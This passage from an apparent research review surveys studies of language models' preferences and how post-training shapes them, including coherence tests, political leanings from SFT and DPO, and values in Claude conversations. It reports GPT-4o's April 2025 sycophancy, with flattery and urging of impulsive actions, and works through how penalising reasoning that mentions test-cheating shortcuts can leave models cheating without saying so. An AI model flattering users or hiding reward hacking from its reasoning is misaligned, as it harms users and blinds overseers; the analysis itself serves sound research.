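Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, did this with seven models, including GPT-5.4 mini and DeepSeek V3.2. Utilities fitted to the models' choices about countries, religions, animal species and policies predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. The models then wrote essays, grant abstracts, reports on technical incidents and translations, which the prompt described as competition entries. If an entry won, a sponsor would fund a particular outcome, taken from either the top or the bottom third of that model's own ranking. A panel of language models compared the entries without seeing the outcomes. The researchers also varied other parts of the prompt:

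| Version tested | Compared with | Share of comparisons won |
|---|---|---|
| Funds an outcome the model ranks high | Funds an outcome it ranks low | 51.2% |
| Urges the model to make an effort | No such appeal | 76.8% |
| Calls the model "world-class" | Calls it "skilled" | 61.2% |
| Funds a harmful cause | Mentions no cause | 40.5% |

The models wrote better when urged to, but the prospect of a preferred outcome made no reliable difference. They wrote worse when the work served a harmful cause. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained models to avoid, so an aversion to harm may have affected the models' behaviour in a way that their ranking of countries did not.

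A preference can show in a model's actions as well as in the quality of its writing. *Value Leakage* (2026) reports that models' persistence in an agentic task leading to a donation depended on who would receive the money. In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026), models' single choices implied more concern for the partner's payoff and for the environment than their moves in strategic games did.

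Models' preferences look less coherent when outcomes differ by degree. In *Incoherent Values?*, Ajayi, Chowdhury and Lazar (2026) took 100 outcomes from *Utility Engineering* and had a language model write versions of each, giving seven steps from least to most desirable. A model that prefers A to B should also prefer an improved A to B, so they compared every version with 30 other outcomes and counted how often the win rate rose or held steady at every step.

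| Model | Without reasoning | With reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 nano | 25.3% | 58.2% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 54.1% | 74.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 41.3% | 58.6% |

One small dip fails a seven-step sequence, so low scores do not mean the choices were random. But the largest model was less coherent than the middle one, with or without reasoning, so coherence did not consistently increase with model size in this family.

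Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a model may have several rankings and use different ones on different occasions. If it ranks three options A-B-C a third of the time, B-C-A a third and C-A-B a third, each ranking is consistent, yet overall the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, each two-thirds of the time. In seven open models, Chawla et al. found more inconsistency than any single ranking with independent random noise could explain, even when the prompt and the order of options stayed the same.

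A mixture of rankings often predicted the choices better than a single ranking. For moral dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit, one ranking was enough to describe the choices of Gemma 4 31B, while describing those of DeepSeek-R1 14B took almost five and those of people about 2.6. Chawla and colleagues think the rankings may come from the many people who wrote the pretraining text and annotated the feedback, which would fit the idea of a model as a set of characters. However, it also took almost five rankings to describe OLMo 3 7B's answers about which of two American cities had more people. Differences in values cannot explain that, so some of the apparent plurality in moral choices may also come from unreliable judgment.

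### Whether feedback produced these preferences

Mazeika and colleagues list only chat models, so the coherence they found could have come from pretraining, SFT or preference training. They also found that more capable models had more similar utilities, and suggest, without testing it, that overlapping pretraining data is the reason.

Giving base models the same choices would produce results that are hard to interpret, because a base model may not answer in the required form. A large rise in coherence after post-training might then show only that the model had learned to answer multiple-choice questions.

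Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, therefore began with SFT, which taught base models to answer with the number of an option, and varied the opinions in the training data. They used survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, had different majority answers. Between 0% and 100% of the training answers matched the first group. After training, they measured

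agreement = n₁ / (n₁ + n₂)

where n₁ and n₂ are the numbers of questions on which the model gave the first and the second group's majority answer.

When the test questions restated ones from training, the models' rate of agreement was further from 50% than the training mixture was. This effect was strongest with SFT alone and with sequences ending in DPO. Agreement also moved in the same direction on questions that training had not covered, so the models had learned more than a list of answers. But this shift was smaller and levelled off once the mixture was more lopsided than 30 to 70, so they had not learned a full political outlook.

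In another test with Llama 3.1 8B, a second round of SFT on balanced data removed a leaning, whereas DPO on the same data left most of it in place. Student models also picked up leanings from a partisan teacher model's outputs on ordinary tasks, with no explicit opinion questions. The earlier experiment with ratings from four countries found no such effect, but its raters only chose between responses written by other models, while this teacher wrote the responses itself. The study shows that preference training can produce or preserve consistent opinions. Because its data came from survey majorities, it cannot show which opinions AI companies' raters have passed on.

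Other comparisons with base models suggest that the effect of post-training varies. *Whose Norms?* (2026) found that the instruction-tuned versions of Llama and Qwen were more likely than their base models to let personal preference override a cultural norm, but the shifts differed between model families. The paper links the shifts to the developers' stated training aims, but this link is at best a correlation. Researchers can avoid multiple-choice answers by reading word probabilities, as in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, or by classifying written responses, as Bhatia and colleagues did.

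### Values in ordinary conversations

*Values in the Wild* (2025), by Huang, Durmus and colleagues at Anthropic, examined the values Claude expresses in real use. The researchers sampled 700,000 anonymised conversations with Claude from one week in February 2025 and removed those that were purely factual or unlikely to involve values, which left 308,210. They then used a language model to identify the values Claude's responses expressed in each conversation, without giving it a fixed list to choose from. This produced 3,307 distinct values, which they grouped as practical, epistemic (concerned with knowledge), social, protective or personal.

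Some values, such as helpfulness and transparency, recurred across many kinds of conversation, while others depended on the task. Claude tended to stress healthy boundaries when giving relationship advice, historical accuracy when discussing controversial events, and human agency when discussing the ethics of technology. Harm prevention appeared mainly when Claude resisted what a user wanted.

A model that had learned one set of phrases for every occasion would not adapt in this way. But the topic alone could account for much of the variation. Good writing about relationships often mentions boundaries, and a base model continuing such a text might mention them too, but the study did not include a base model. The labels also came from a version of Claude, which may have been biased towards finding the values that Anthropic intended.

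Claude strongly supported the user's values in 28.2% of the conversations, reframed them in 6.6% and strongly resisted them in 3.0%. Much of the support may have been appropriate, since most people do not ask for help with anything objectionable, but some of it could have been sycophancy. As in the audits of preference data, the amount of agreement is hard to interpret unless we know how often the user was right.

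### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-documented failure connected with human feedback in a widely used model began on 25 April 2025, when OpenAI updated the version of GPT-4o in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions. OpenAI began to roll back the update on 28 April and finished about a day later.

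OpenAI normally follows SFT with reinforcement learning on several reward signals, according to the description that Willison (2025) quotes. This update added another, based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. These ratings are human feedback, but InstructGPT's contractors compared responses, while a ChatGPT user rates a single answer to their own question, usually with no alternative to compare it with. Shapira and colleagues expect the bias towards agreement to be greatest in this situation.

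OpenAI could establish what it had changed and how the new model behaved, but it was less certain how the two were connected. In *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), it first attributed the problem to too much attention to short-term feedback. Three days later, in a fuller account, it said it believed the changes had weakened the primary reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check, as Futurism's *Flattening Flattery* reports. The update had also changed how the model used memory and added fresher data, and OpenAI said only that these changes together may have tipped the model towards sycophancy. It did not publish a comparison of versions trained with and without the new reward signal.

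The suspected mechanism is that giving the thumbs signal enough weight can make the combined reward favour sycophancy, even if nobody decided to reward it. Suppose the primary reward favours correcting a mistaken user by 1 point, and the thumbs signal favours agreeing by 1 point. If the thumbs signal has 20% of the weight, the combined reward favours correction by 0.6. At 60%, it favours agreement by 0.2.

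According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, an article on the episode, OpenAI's tests before release did not detect the problem. Testers had instructions to look at tone and style but none about sycophancy, though some felt that the model was slightly "off". The company released it anyway because users in A/B tests, which give different versions to different groups, had responded well. Those tests probably could not have corrected the reward, since they also depended on users' immediate reactions.

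After the rollback, OpenAI promised in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* to change its training and system prompts to steer the model away from sycophancy, and to add more safeguards for honesty. OpenAI later said that such behaviour problems would be able to block a release, and that it had not given enough attention to people seeking personal advice and would make this a larger part of its safety work, as Constellation Research's *OpenAI delivers postmortem on GPT-4o's sycophancy* reports. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thought that using thumbs-up data at all was risky because nobody understood all the ways it could go wrong.

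Encouraging someone's anger or a rash decision changes the advice itself, whereas flattery alone could have been a habit of phrasing. The update seems to have strengthened a general tendency to please, which carried over to conversations where pleasing people could harm them. If the thumbs signal was responsible, the model had learned something that generalised, but it matched users' immediate approval more closely than what they would have wanted on reflection.

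### A penalty on written reasoning

A training signal can also change what a model writes about its behaviour more than it changes the behaviour itself. Suppose a developer penalises a model whenever the reasoning it writes before its answer mentions a shortcut, such as cheating on a programming test. Before this training, the model takes 100 shortcuts and mentions 90 of them. Afterwards, it takes 60 and mentions 30, so the number it leaves out rises from 10 to 30.

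Mentions of shortcuts have fallen by two thirds, but total shortcuts have fallen by only 40%, and hidden shortcuts have tripled. A developer who counted only the mentions would overestimate the improvement.

A model can avoid a penalty for shortcuts described in its reasoning text either by solving the task properly or by taking the shortcut without mentioning it. In the formula for the ideal policy, the penalty lowers the odds of an openly described shortcut relative to every other response, but it doesn't change the odds of a hidden shortcut relative to an honest solution. Training can therefore remove mentions of a behaviour from the reasoning while the model continues the behaviour itself.

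The penalty in this example is not a human rating, but raters face a similar limit because they can only penalise faults they can see.

### Dashes where users asked for plain prose

Em dashes are a small, easily counted example of unwanted formatting. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) asked twelve models for essays on ten everyday topics. Half of the prompts also told the models to write flowing prose without markdown, the markup that produces headings, bullets and bold text. This instruction removed nearly all markdown from every model's essays, but its effect on em dashes varied widely between models.

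| Model | Em dashes per 1,000 words, no restriction | With the prose instruction |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 10.62 | 9.10 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 9.09 | 0.19 |
| DeepSeek V3 | 6.95 | 5.41 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 3.53 | 0.00 |
| Llama 3.3 70B Instruct | 0.00 | 0.00 |

In a separate run, GPT-4.1 still used 3.86 em dashes per 1,000 words when the prompt explicitly banned them. Eight published essays by people averaged 3.23, with a range from 0.33 to 17.12, so a high rate alone is not unusual. The model's continued use of em dashes despite the ban is a clearer sign of an ingrained habit than the rate is.

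Freeburg argues that pretraining on text full of markdown makes models inclined to mark breaks with dashes, and that RLHF then amplifies the habit because raters like writing that looks well organised. The only comparison with a base model is evidence against this amplification. The base version of Llama 3.1 8B produced four em dashes and 28 markdown features in about 8,200 words, while the tuned version produced no dashes and five features.

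Freeburg also uses "RLHF" as shorthand for everything after pretraining, and acknowledges that the theory is hard to refute, since it can explain high rates of dashes as amplification and low rates as suppression. The differences between companies suggest that post-training affects dash use, but they could come from the SFT examples or from differences in pretraining data. A better test would take a model that uses many dashes and count them in its base version, after SFT, and after training on human comparisons.
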